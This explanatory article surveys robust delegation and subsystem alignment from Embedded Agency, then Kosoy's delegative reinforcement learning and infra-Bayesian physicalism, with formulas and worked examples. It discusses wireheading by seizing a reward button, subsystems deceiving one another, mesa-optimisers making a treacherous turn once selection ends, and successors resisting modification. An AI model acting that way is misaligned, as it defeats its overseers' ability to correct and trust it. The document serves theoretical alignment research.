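# Robust delegation as an alignment protocol: PreDCA and Physicalist Superimitation

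## Robust delegation and subsystem alignment, as posed in 2018

Robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can build or become a more capable successor that still pursues its goals. Subsystem alignment is the problem of how an agent made of parts can keep those parts from pursuing goals of their own. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat them as two of four open problems facing any agent that is part of the world it acts on. The paper collects posts they wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the autumn of 2018.

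Handing human goals to a more capable AI is one case of robust delegation. A later protocol for AI alignment, the task of building AI systems that serve the goals people intend, aims to do this. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Vanessa Kosoy (2023) describes an AI that uses hypotheses about the physical universe to identify which agent is its user, infers what that agent wants and acts on it. She called the protocol PreDCA in 2022 and Physicalist Superimitation in 2023. It is based on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework whose hypotheses describe the universe without giving any agent a privileged place in it. The protocol is still an informal specification.

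### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

Demski and Garrabrant introduce their subject with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and changes only through the controller. His mind can hold every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not part of the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. Her own decision is a fact about that world, her mind is too small to hold an accurate model of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else.

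Agents like Alexei have a well-developed theory, which uses the following terms. A policy specifies what an agent does next after every possible history of actions and observations. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. A hypothesis is a possible description of the world, and the prior is the weight an agent gives each hypothesis before it has evidence. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

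Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, puts these pieces together. At step k, AIXI picks the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where the a's are actions, the o's observations, the r's rewards and m the last step. The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, and q is a program of length ℓ(q) bits that plays the part of a possible world. The last sum collects every program that would answer the agent's actions with exactly the given observations and rewards, and counts each one at 2 to the power of minus its length, so a program ten bits shorter than another weighs 1,024 times as much. This weighting, the Solomonoff prior, is a formal version of Occam's razor: worlds of low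 Kolmogorov complexity get most of the weight. The bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The alternating sums and maxima then average over what the world might send back and choose the best reply at each step, from the last step back to the present one.

Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is uncomputable, so it is not among its own hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". In Kosoy's programme they are called Cartesian agents. Their hypotheses are about their own actions and observations, so they hold a privileged place in their picture of the world.

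An embedded agent such as Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as its environment. These four traits are connected (for instance, an agent can improve itself because it has parts), but they suggest dividing the subject into four problems. Decision theory is about how to choose when the choice is a fact about the world. Embedded world-models are about how to represent a world larger than the representation. The other two problems are robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

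### Robust delegation

The setting resembles a principal-agent problem in economics, with an unusual distribution of power. The initial agent decides exactly what the successor will be like, but the successor is much more intelligent, and once it exists the initial agent may be unable to follow what it does. Nobody can yet say precisely what it would mean for a successor not to be malicious, which Demski and Garrabrant consider a more fundamental difficulty than the risk that one turns out to be malicious.

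This problem arises when a human builds an AI to help with human goals, when an agent wants to rely on its future self, and when an AI designs a smarter AI. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018) calls the last case "stable self-improvement". Royal families face a similar problem with succession, as do organisations that have to keep their purpose after their founders leave.

In a comment on the LessWrong version of Demski and Garrabrant's *Robust Delegation* (2018), Garrabrant argued that cases other than a human delegating to an AI are part of the problem itself, not just illustrations of it. He granted that choosing a successor looks like a stretch as a fundamental part of agency, next to making decisions and having models. But continuing to pursue the same goals over time looks much more fundamental, and for an embedded agent it is the same problem, because the future self is another part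 of the environment. He attributed the difference people feel between the two to a fact about people, who find it much easier to change gradually than to clone themselves and alter the clone. A full solution would therefore have to cover an agent's own growth as well as the transfer of human goals to a machine.

#### Trusting what one cannot predict

Most work on the human case starts from the human's side, but Demski and Garrabrant ask the reader to take the helper's side and play a value-learning game with a toddler. The game is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a robot tries to help a human while still learning what the human wants. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything, or may be pursuing something defined by a picture of the world that the helper can see makes no sense. The helper can also make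 the toddler seem to want almost anything by choosing the right questions. A much more capable AI would be in roughly the same position with its user.

A helper has to be more capable than the agent it helps in order to be useful, which makes the helped agent a poor supervisor. For example, in updateless decision theory, an agent chooses how it will react to every possible observation before it makes any. Such an agent never disagrees with its later self, but its earlier, less capable self has to do the larger search. With 10 possible actions and 20 possible observations, choosing after an observation means comparing 10 actions, while choosing in advance means comparing 10^20 ways of reacting.

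The initial agent needs a way to trust that its successor will apply its intelligence to the right goals, even when it can't predict exactly what the successor will do. Demski and Garrabrant call this Vingean reflection. For example, someone driving to an unfamiliar city plans the route but leaves the individual turns of the wheel to a later self. Ordinary Bayesian decision theory handles this badly because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. A logically omniscient agent that knows its future self will be rational already knows which optimal policy that self will follow, so it doesn't need to rely on trust.

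Attempts to do better have to avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. The Löbian obstacle comes from Löb's theorem (1955), which shows that a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can already prove P. A system that could prove this for every P would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. An agent runs into this obstacle if it trusts its successor because the successor reasons by the same rules, since that requires it to trust all its own proofs. In the procrastination paradox, an agent that trusts its future selves without any reason stays consistent, but it can put a task off forever because it expects a later self to do it. Results by 2019 covered only limited decision procedures, such as agents that aim for a threshold of acceptability and stop there.

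#### Proxies that fail under pressure

When the successor is a separate agent, the initial agent also has to convey its goals, and it may be unable to write them down. Whatever it writes instead is a proxy, and so is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. David Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms for this breakdown in 2018, and Demski and Garrabrant discuss each of them.

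Regressional Goodhart is the mildest type. Height correlates with skill at basketball, but a team picked for height alone will play worse than the correlation suggests, because choosing the highest scores on a noisy measure also selects for noise. Bayesian estimation can correct for this. Suppose a true value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A reading of 10.5 then almost certainly means a true value of 0.5, because the alternative, 20.5, is extremely improbable. However, the correction often takes too much computation, and it can be trusted only if the agent's prior includes something close to the real world, which an agent smaller than its world cannot assume.

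In the extremal form, strong optimisation pushes the agent into a region where the proxy no longer correlates with the goal, often without warning. One partial remedy is Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, which draws at random from the best-scoring fraction f of a trusted distribution over actions. The designer specifies a distribution on which the proxy's average error is at most c. In the worst case, all of the error falls within the top fraction, so the expected overestimate is at most c/f, or 100c when f is 1 per cent. The bound requires no knowledge of the true goal, but it does require a trusted distribution, and nobody has said where that should come from. A quantiliser also has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilisers, which is a serious defect in a theory of delegation.

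In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent manipulates the proxy on purpose. This can happen even with helpers that one builds oneself, because a large enough space of candidate designs will contain some that behave as adversaries, and a powerful enough search can find them. Demski and Garrabrant expect the four types to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial, so success against the early ones is weak evidence about the later ones.

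#### Stable pointers to value

If writing the goals down fails, the successor might use its greater intelligence to learn them. The simplest way to arrange this is to give AIXI's programmers a button that delivers reward when they like what they see. AIXI then has a strong incentive to seize the button, known as wireheading, because it can get more reward by controlling the button than by pleasing the programmers. Moving the button inside the agent, as a black box that judges events and even punishes tampering, does not remove the incentive, because the agent still gains by making the box output high numbers.

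A small change in design removes this problem. An agent can evaluate each plan by applying its present utility function to the expected outcome, instead of predicting how much reward a future device will give. A plan to corrupt the utility function then scores poorly under the current one. Daniel Dewey proposed such agents in 2011 and called them observation-utility maximisers. They can still learn, because the designer supplies a prior over utility functions and the agent narrows it down with evidence.

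The remaining difficulties concern what the agent learns from. It has to identify humans in the world, and wireheading could return if its object recogniser is only decent. Even an agent that correctly finds value in the human might prefer to change the human. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. Handing it out would make their preferences very easy to satisfy. In each of these cases, they argue, whatever the design marks as the source of value becomes a target for tampering. A stable pointer to value would refer indirectly to what someone wants without giving the agent a reason to tamper with it.

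By 2018, researchers had partial ideas about how to achieve robust delegation. Tom Everitt and colleagues had shown in 2017 that the structure of the feedback matters a great deal. If each state is judged from a different state, a corrupt state can no longer be the source of its own favorable rating. Paul Christiano had proposed making the original agent more capable instead of building a new one, by having many simulated copies of it work on pieces of a problem. But a person with that much computing power could easily start a brute-force search and get back something that works against them.

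Corrigibility belongs to the same cluster of problems. A corrigible successor lets its predecessor modify it, or even helps, although almost any goal gives it a reason to resist.

### Subsystem alignment

The brute-force search leads to the second problem, subsystem alignment. An agent can't think in one indivisible step, so it has to break its work into smaller computations, some of which may be pursuing goals.

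*Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) begins with a deliberately crude design. An epistemic subsystem tries to hold accurate beliefs, and an instrumental subsystem acts, using those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the instrumental subsystem becomes much more capable than the epistemic one, its easiest route to a good score may be to deceive it. Garrabrant sketched the reverse case in a comment on the post. A far too powerful epistemic subsystem, whose goal is to make the map match the territory, might accept a little inaccuracy now to gain control, then make the territory simpler and so easier to predict. He thought this scenario unrealistic, and expected a badly built system to go off in some random direction long before it optimised so faithfully what its programmers had asked for.

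The example motivates a requirement called robustness to relative scale, which means that a design should not depend on its parts being about equally powerful. The design should also keep working if it gets better at optimising, and fail safely if it gets worse. Generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones, are not robust to relative scale. If one network gets too far ahead, the other has nothing left to learn from and training can collapse.

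Designers still have reason to build an agent with divided aims, because subgoals make hard tasks feasible. An agent that builds houses may need a part that works on stairs, but not one that cares only about stairs and would sacrifice the house to them. The subgoal has to point back to the main goal. Robust delegation poses the same problem, except that a successor is larger than its principal and can, in principle, learn everything the principal values. A subsystem has to be smaller than the whole, so a stair-builder can't carry the entire goal of house-building without becoming a second house-builder. The designer therefore needs a way to get a part to do its task, rather than convince the rest of the system that it has done it, without giving it the full set of goals.

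Demski and Garrabrant are fairly relaxed about subsystems that humans design or that an AI sets up explicitly, because someone who could avoid misalignment by design and delegate goals robustly could probably handle those too. Subsystems found by search are harder to handle. Eventually a problem-solver has divided a task as far as it knows how and must try things out. For example, programmers find it easier to write a program that searches for a good translation system than to write the translation system itself. A strong enough search over a rich enough space may return something that is itself an optimiser. The search process is then called the base optimiser, and what it finds is called a mesa-optimiser, a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed at length in 2019.

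The search keeps a mesa-optimiser because it scored well on the base objective in the cases that the search checked. The mesa-optimiser's own objective is likely to be simpler and merely correlated with good scores. For example, a process that selects for pizza might find an optimiser whose objective is kneading dough. The two objectives coincide during selection, but in new conditions a capable mesa-optimiser may find and exploit the differences between them. It may also understand the process that selected it, and perform well only until it sees signs that selection is over. Nick Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

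Computability theory shows how little protection testing offers. Suppose an observer who cannot read the code needs a program that prints 1 forever, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Among all programs of length L that eventually print a 0, let BB(L) be the largest number of 1s printed before the first 0. To be certain of an arbitrary program of length L, the observer must watch it print BB(L) ones. BB is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. Averaging over all programs of that length does not help, because their number grows only exponentially, and a Busy Beaver function divided by an exponential still grows faster than any computable function. Preferring fast programs does not help either, because a slightly longer program can run for far longer before it prints a 0. Watching outputs alone therefore cannot provide complete assurance, though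 reading the code might still provide a basis for trust.

Two commenters on the LessWrong post thought the danger was overstated for ordinary subsystems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, observed that Demski and Garrabrant seemed to assume subagents with long-term goals. He gave the example of a person writing a blog post, who treats it as a subgoal to complete in limited time using familiar methods, and does not optimise for blog posts at all costs. The blogger nostalgebraist, who builds machine learning models for a living, pointed out that many subsystems have such narrow outputs that little could go wrong even if a superhuman intelligence produced them. Manheim replied that the problem arises because the system cannot pass its full objective to the subsystem, whether or not the subsystem is intelligent.

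The objections are persuasive when a designer chooses the part and the channel through which it acts. They are less persuasive for a part whose output has to be rich. An agent's model of the world is the obvious example, because every decision depends on it and a search for good models is the sort of search that might return an optimiser.

### The learning-theoretic agenda

Demski and Garrabrant presented all this as an intellectual puzzle and said explicitly that they were not offering a strategy for making AI safe. Their problems were largely a rearrangement of an earlier MIRI research agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein. Kosoy, who was an independent researcher supported by MIRI when Will Petillo recorded his *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, aims more directly at safety. She wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, built on learning theory, that would let researchers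 prove that a given AI design is aligned under stated assumptions. She compares this to cryptography, where a security proof shifts doubt from the whole system to its assumptions but doesn't protect someone who uses a birthday as a password.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also starts from AIXI, which it breaks down into Bayesian updating to learn starting from ignorance, the Solomonoff prior to prefer simple worlds, and expected utility maximisation to choose plans. Five key problems follow from what AIXI leaves out.

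1. Computational resource constraints: nothing real can run AIXI, and a usable theory has to describe agents with limited computing power.
2. Frequentist guarantees: AIXI does well on average over many possible worlds, while a learner needs some assurance about the one world it is in, including a world with irreversible mistakes, or traps.
3. Value ontology: AIXI's utility depends on what it observes, while people care about things they never observe, such as how many strangers have malaria.
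4. Cartesian privilege: AIXI measures simplicity in terms of its own actions and observations, while physics is simple in terms of particles and fields and horribly complicated as a description of the light on somebody's retina.
5. Descriptive agent theory: AIXI defines an ideal agent, but gives no way to look at a physical system and tell whether it is an agent and what it wants.

Kosoy cites Demski and Garrabrant as prior work only under Cartesian privilege, but the overlap is wider. A reader who had written a long critical review of her mathematics commented under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that he used to send people to the embedded agency posts for the motivating questions, and could now recommend her overview too. Value ontology and Cartesian privilege both concern an agent that must care about a world it is part of. Descriptive agent theory bears on both robust delegation and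 subsystem alignment, because Kosoy wants to use it to learn human values by treating humans as agents, and to study how agents, including mesa-optimisers, arise by accident. The same theory might locate both the user that an AI should serve and an unwanted optimiser inside the AI.

Any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour, so observation alone seems to allow almost any account of what someone wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concluded that inferring preferences purely from behaviour is essentially impossible, but Kosoy argues the opposite. She also disagrees with the objection that humans are too irrational to have a utility function. When people learn of their irrational choices, they recognise many of them as mistakes and change course, which suggests to her that the irrationality comes from limited computing power, limited information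 or noise rather than from what they want.

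## The first restatement, 2018–2021: learning with a trusted advisor

Kosoy first approached robust delegation as a learning problem. An AI that starts out ignorant of the world has to learn to act well without doing anything irreparable, and a person who knows the dangers can take over at critical moments. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proved a guarantee for a simple version of this arrangement. The guarantee concerns how much reward the AI collects, and it assumes that the reward measures what the user values.

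### Regret and traps

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an unknown environment and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Kosoy models the environment as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a function R that assigns every state a reward between 0 and 1. The utility of an infinite history x of states is

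$$U(x,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n R(x_n)$$

where γ, the time discount, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63 per cent of the weight. As γ approaches 1, the agent's horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, grows without limit.

The regret of a policy π in an environment M is the expected utility of the best policy for M minus the expected utility of π:

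$$\mathrm{Reg}_M^{\pi}(\gamma) = \mathrm{EU}_M^{*}(\gamma) - \mathrm{EU}_M^{\pi}(\gamma)$$

An agent that has to learn about M usually incurs some regret, because learning takes time. It counts as having learned if its regret falls to zero as γ approaches 1, whichever candidate environment is the real one. A proven upper limit on regret, called a regret bound, also shows how fast the agent learns. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives this as one reason to want such bounds in alignment, because an AI meant to learn human values must have enough information to learn them within a practical time.

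A trap is an irreversible transition after which an agent can no longer do well, and traps can make a regret bound impossible. Suppose that in one world action A leads to permanent ruin and action B to permanent success, and in another world the effects are swapped. The reward at every step is 0 after ruin and 1 after success. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in until it has chosen, so it picks A with the same probability p in both. Its expected regret per step is p in the first world and 1 − p in the second, so it is at least 1/2 in one of them, however long the horizon. AIXI's hypotheses include both worlds, so AIXI cannot have a regret bound that covers all of its hypotheses.

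As the horizon grows, the reward lost to an ordinary mistake becomes a smaller share of the total, but the share lost to a trap does not shrink. Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that the environment has no traps or by dividing time into episodes. In one common version of the episodic approach, they judge each episode from the state in which the previous one left the agent, so a fatal step counts against the agent only once. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees of this kind, over a sufficiently general class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. This would be unacceptable in surgery or controlling a spaceship, unless a simulation could reproduce every relevant detail of the real task.

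Kosoy also meant traps to cover some problems of embedded agency. In 2018 she suggested treating the agent's destruction, or a change to its source code, as a move into a state it can never leave. The reward for that state would be the expected utility of the universe continuing without the agent. This brings events beyond the agent's lifetime into ordinary reinforcement learning, but the agent cannot learn about them by trial because the first trial leaves it no chance to use what it learned. She also classed corruption of the user, or of the user's communication channel, as a kind of trap. In all these cases the AI needs knowledge it cannot safely get from experience.

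### Handing decisions to an advisor

People who can perform a task know many of its dangers, but their knowledge is partly intuitive and hard to write down as a formal prior. In delegative reinforcement learning, the AI acquires this knowledge by watching a human advisor. In each round, the AI either acts or delegates the choice of action to the advisor. When it delegates, it observes the advisor's choice and the new state.

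The AI starts with N equally probable hypotheses. Each one pairs a rule for how the world responds to actions with a policy that the advisor might be following. Kosoy's algorithm then runs as follows.

1. At the start of each interval of T rounds, the AI draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and adopts a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, the AI checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still holds. If so, the AI acts. If the advisor would never take the action under one of those hypotheses, the AI delegates.
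3. After observing the result, the AI updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The algorithm avoids the dilemma in the two-action example. The AI does not know whether A or B is ruinous, but it knows that the advisor would avoid the ruinous action in either case. If it draws the hypothesis that A is ruinous, it prefers B. The advisor would never take B if B were ruinous, so the AI delegates. When the advisor takes B, the probability that B is ruinous drops to zero, and the AI knows that A is the ruinous action.

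The guarantee depends on the advisor being what Kosoy calls ε-sane. In every state, such an advisor takes only actions that preserve the best value attainable in the long run, and takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε. The second requirement is weak. With 100 actions, all safe, even an advisor who picks uniformly at random is ε-sane for any ε below 1/100. An AI that always delegated to this advisor would be safe but perform badly, so a low-regret AI has to outperform its advisor, much as a useful successor has to outperform its principal.

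The demand for safety is much stronger, and Jessica Taylor questioned it in 2018. An advisor who makes sane choices alone may not make them while an AI is changing the surroundings. If the AI is carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor, an advisor who does not understand reactors cannot tell which next steps are safe. Kosoy agreed that the problem was real and proposed that the advisor keep a "diary" of their reasoning as part of the environment. The advisor would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation of reactors, so the AI would have to write that explanation before building one. Taylor thought this amounted to requiring transparency. Kosoy replied that it was interesting because the transparency would follow from the learning setup, without a separate technique. The reply is plausible for plans that a person can understand once they are explained, but it leaves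 open what happens with plans that no explanation makes clear to the advisor.

Kosoy wanted to handle self-improvement in the same way. At first, the AI would only propose changes to its own code, explaining each in ordinary language, and the advisor would decide whether to accept them. To avoid manipulating the advisor, the AI would give only explanations that the advisor might have written. Self-improvement is the part of the scheme closest to the wider problem of robust delegation, in which an agent builds its own successor, but the 2019 theorem does not cover it.

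### What the regret bound guarantees

If the advisor is ε-sane under every hypothesis and γ is close enough to 1, Kosoy shows that there is a policy whose regret satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg} < C\left(N^6 \ln N\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\right)(\bar{t}+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

in each of the N possible worlds. Here C is a fixed constant, |𝒜| is the number of actions and t̄ measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be, averaged over the hypotheses. As γ approaches 1, the right-hand side goes to zero, so the AI learns to do almost as well as an agent that knew the world from the start.

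The bound shrinks slowly as the horizon grows because of the fourth root. Cutting it to a tenth takes a horizon 10,000 times as long. Going from 10 hypotheses to 100, with everything else fixed, multiplies N⁶ by a million and doubles ln N, so keeping the same bound takes a horizon two million times as long. The algorithm may do better than its bound, but these figures show that the result is far from covering an AI with a rich model of the world.

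Kosoy also bounds how often the AI has to ask for help. With high probability, the number of delegations grows no faster than the fourth root of the horizon. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, for example, the bound on delegations grows tenfold. The advisor's share of the decisions therefore tends to zero as the horizon grows.

The proof bounds the number of delegations by counting the information the AI gains from them. When the AI delegates because its hypotheses disagree about an action, the hypothesis it is following has probability at least η, and under that hypothesis the advisor takes the action with probability greater than ε. At least one other hypothesis, also with probability at least η, rules the action out. The advisor's choice is therefore evidence about which hypothesis is true, and on average it reduces the AI's uncertainty by at least an amount proportional to ηε.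 Kosoy obtains a similar estimate for the rarer case in which the AI has no preferred action left. Since the AI's uncertainty starts at ln N, the expected number of delegations is at most of the order of ln N/(ηε).

Because of the threshold η, the AI may discard the true hypothesis after a misleading run of observations, and could then enter a trap. The probability of discarding it is at most η(N − 1). A lower threshold makes this less likely but allows more delegations. Kosoy lets η shrink as the horizon grows, so the probability of this error tends to zero, though the theorem does not rule out disaster.

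These results answer part of the question of trust. A user who accepts the assumptions has a reason to rely on the AI without predicting its individual actions, which is what Demski and Garrabrant wanted from Vingean reflection. But the assumptions are restrictive. There must be finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, one of the hypotheses must be true, and the AI must see the complete state of the world at every step. Someone also has to set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a chosen time discount. In practice, an advisor would also have to be ready to step in at any moment, and an action would need to have the same effects whether the advisor or the AI took it. Kosoy acknowledged in 2018 that these last two requirements were unrealistic.

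Traps were still an open problem in 2023. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, even approximating the best Bayesian policy is NP-hard when traps are possible and there are only a few deterministic hypotheses, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. One direction it proposes, the Expanding Safety Envelope, starts from actions the designer already knows to be safe. By exploring those, the AI may discover more safe actions, which it can then explore too. Researchers would compare the AI with the best policy that uses only actions discoverable this way. With a rich prior, however, an AI could establish the safety of new actions only approximately.

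### Where the reward comes from

The 2019 theorem does not cover how an AI could find out what its user wants. The hypotheses differ on how the world works and how the advisor behaves, but they all share the same reward function R. In each round the AI receives a reward that depends on the state, and Kosoy's proof concerns only how well the AI collects that reward.

This leaves unsolved the problem that AIXI might seize its reward button. If R counts every press of the button as reward and the AI can take control of it, seizing the button is optimal, so an advisor who always leaves it alone is not ε-sane and the theorem does not apply. If R instead gives a low score to states in which the AI has seized the button, the advisor can be ε-sane. But the designer must then specify, as a function of the state, how honest reward differs from stolen reward, which requires writing down part of the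 goal that delegation was supposed to convey.

Kosoy saw other difficulties with a reward signal supplied by hand. A person would have to score the state of the whole universe by their values, and for a long-term goal the signal might carry almost no information until the AI had achieved the goal. So she also studied delegative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI infers the goal from what the advisor does. Her regret bound for that protocol requires the optimal action to be the advisor's most likely choice at every step, so the advisor must already be fairly good at the task.

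She illustrates what demonstration cannot convey with a $100 bet on a chess game against Garry Kasparov. A person who expects to lose will refuse. An AI that could beat Kasparov cannot tell from the refusal whether the person is afraid of losing, does not want the money or thinks playing chess is wrong. People can often recognise a good result they could not have produced, but their behaviour alone does not reveal this judgement.

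In a protocol she called Learning by Teaching, the AI would therefore also offer advice. A human advisor normally advises a human operator, who acts on the world. The AI can watch them both or take the place of either. If the operator acts differently after receiving advice, the AI has evidence that the advice served the operator's goal, even when the operator could not have thought of it alone. But some advice might manipulate the operator, so the AI again has to learn from the humans which advice is safe to give.

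A reward signal also has the problem of value ontology, because it can depend only on what the AI observes, while users also care about facts hidden from the AI. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects to one obvious fix, which is to score each sequence of observations by the expected value of the hidden facts given those observations. It argues that this score averages over many possible universes, so a guarantee about the score need not hold for the hidden facts in the actual one. The fix also provides no common terms for comparing the AI's preferences with the user's, because the AI and the user observe different things and no natural joint prior covers both.

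## Infra-Bayesian physicalism, 2021: deciding which programs the universe runs

In late 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, which gives an AI and its user common terms for stating their preferences. Its main mathematical tool, the bridge transform, determines, for a given hypothesis, which programs the universe runs. If people and AI systems are programs in the relevant sense, the transform can also determine which agents exist.

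### Why a Cartesian agent cannot point at its user

A Cartesian agent may learn to predict a user's typed messages very well, and its best hypothesis may even simulate the user in detail. But the agent uses only the predictions, and nothing in the form of the hypothesis marks part of the calculation as a person, so an instruction to find the user and do what the user wants has nothing to refer to.

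To use the laws of physics, a Cartesian agent has to add bridge rules. These rules translate particles and fields into pixel values, and motor commands into physical changes. Kosoy and Appel think they probably take more bits to specify than the laws themselves, so the true hypothesis is no longer simple.

A learner with the Solomonoff prior can pick up a thousand-bit rule after about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes, but Kosoy and Appel argue that the extra bits can still matter, because learning time can grow much faster than description length. For example, guessing a password of n binary digits takes on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, so ten more digits multiply the time by about a thousand.

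Bridge rules also distort an agent's judgement of what is plausible. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan 2022), Kosoy gives the example of an AI whose camera is covered with a towel, so that every pixel turns black for the first time. The AI now has to consider whether the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes whenever all its pixels are black. "All pixels are black" is a very short description in the AI's own terms, so this hypothesis is only slightly longer than the ordinary one and gets a similar weight. Physicists would dismiss it, because a law of nature that made an exception for one camera would be extremely contrived.

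A Cartesian agent also cannot make sense of theories about its own origin. Evolution is more credible because it explains why people exist, and people who accept it can predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent cannot reason this way, because it takes its existence for granted and its hypotheses do not cover anything that happened before it existed. This is a serious limitation for an AI that needs to work out who built it.

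### Physicalist hypotheses

A physicalist hypothesis is a space of physical states with a joint belief about those states and the outputs of programs. Kosoy and Appel use the following notation:

- Φ is the set of possible physical states. A state can be a complete history of the universe. Each hypothesis may have its own Φ, so one can describe particles and another quantum fields.
- Γ is the set of all possible assignments of outputs to programs. Each assignment is called a computational universe. With three programs that each output one bit, Γ has 2³ = 8 elements.
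- Θ is the joint belief about Γ and Φ, which links the outputs of programs to physical events.

For example, someone running a long calculation on a computer doesn't yet know the result or what number the screen will show, but does know that the two will match. Θ expresses this kind of connection. The agent does not have to know the connections in advance, because its prior covers many hypotheses with different connections, and it can use evidence to narrow down the hypotheses.

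Many elements of Γ are mathematically impossible. In some, a program that adds 2 and 2 outputs 5. The framework includes them because an agent with limited computing power cannot rule them all out and has to consider what would happen if a program's output were different. Elements of Γ also assign outputs to programs that never halt, which does no harm because the agent will never see evidence about those outputs.

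An imprecise belief is a convex set of probability distributions, which contains every mixture of its members, instead of a single distribution. An agent with such a belief judges each policy by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set. Kosoy and Appel had already built a theory of learning on imprecise beliefs, called infra-Bayesianism, for agents whose hypotheses do not describe the world exactly. Its guarantees require only that the true distribution be in the set, whereas the 2019 theorem on delegation required one exact hypothesis to be true.

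Physicalism also needs this imprecision because an agent that is certain a program outputs 4 cannot meaningfully ask how the universe would look if the output were 5. Kosoy says that with ordinary probability distributions, the bridge transform would imply that more or less every program is always running.

### The bridge transform

The universe runs a program when the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. The bridge transform makes this precise by adding a set α to each pair of a computational universe y and a physical state x. α contains the computational universes compatible with the same physical facts. If every member of α gives a program the same output, the physical facts settle that output, and the program is running. If the members disagree, the facts leave the output at least partly open.

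Let θ be a way of distributing a total weight of at most 1 over triples (y, α, x). The transformed belief Br(Θ) contains θ exactly when it meets two conditions:

$$\operatorname{supp}\theta \subseteq \mathrm{el}_\Gamma \times \Phi$$

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\left[\chi_{\mathrm{el}_\Gamma\times\Phi}\,(s\times \mathrm{id}_{2^\Gamma\times\Phi})_*\,\theta\right]\in\Theta \quad \text{for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

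The parts of these formulas have the following meanings:

- supp θ is the set of triples with positive weight, and el_Γ is the set of pairs (y, α) in which y belongs to α. The upper formula therefore requires the actual outputs to be compatible with the physical facts.
- s is any rule for replacing one computational universe with another. The expression (s × id)∗θ moves the weight from (y, α, x) to (s(y), α, x), which changes the outputs but leaves α and the physical state alone.
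- χ deletes the weight on every triple whose new outputs s(y) lie outside α.
- pr drops α and leaves weights on pairs (y, x). The hypothesis Θ must allow the result.

The transform varies the outputs in every way that leaves the physical facts unchanged, and checks that the hypothesis allows each variation. Kosoy and Appel offer this as an intuition, but say they justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties.

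#### A program with one bit of output

Suppose there is a single program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world is a one-bit record. Under hypothesis A, the record always equals the output. Under hypothesis B, the record is 0 whatever the output is. Neither hypothesis assigns probabilities to the output.

A allows two (output, record) pairs, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose the triple with output 0, α = {0, 1} and record 0 has some weight, which would mean that the physical facts leave the output open. If s swaps the outputs, the new output, 1, is still in α, so the weight moves to the pair (1, 0). A forbids that pair, so the transform rejects the triple. If α is {0} instead, the swap takes the output outside α and χ deletes the weight, so nothing conflicts with A. Under A, the physical facts always settle the output, which means the universe runs the program.

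B allows the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 0). The same swap now moves weight from one allowed pair to the other, so α can be {0, 1}. Changing the output doesn't change the world, and B contains no evidence that the program is running.

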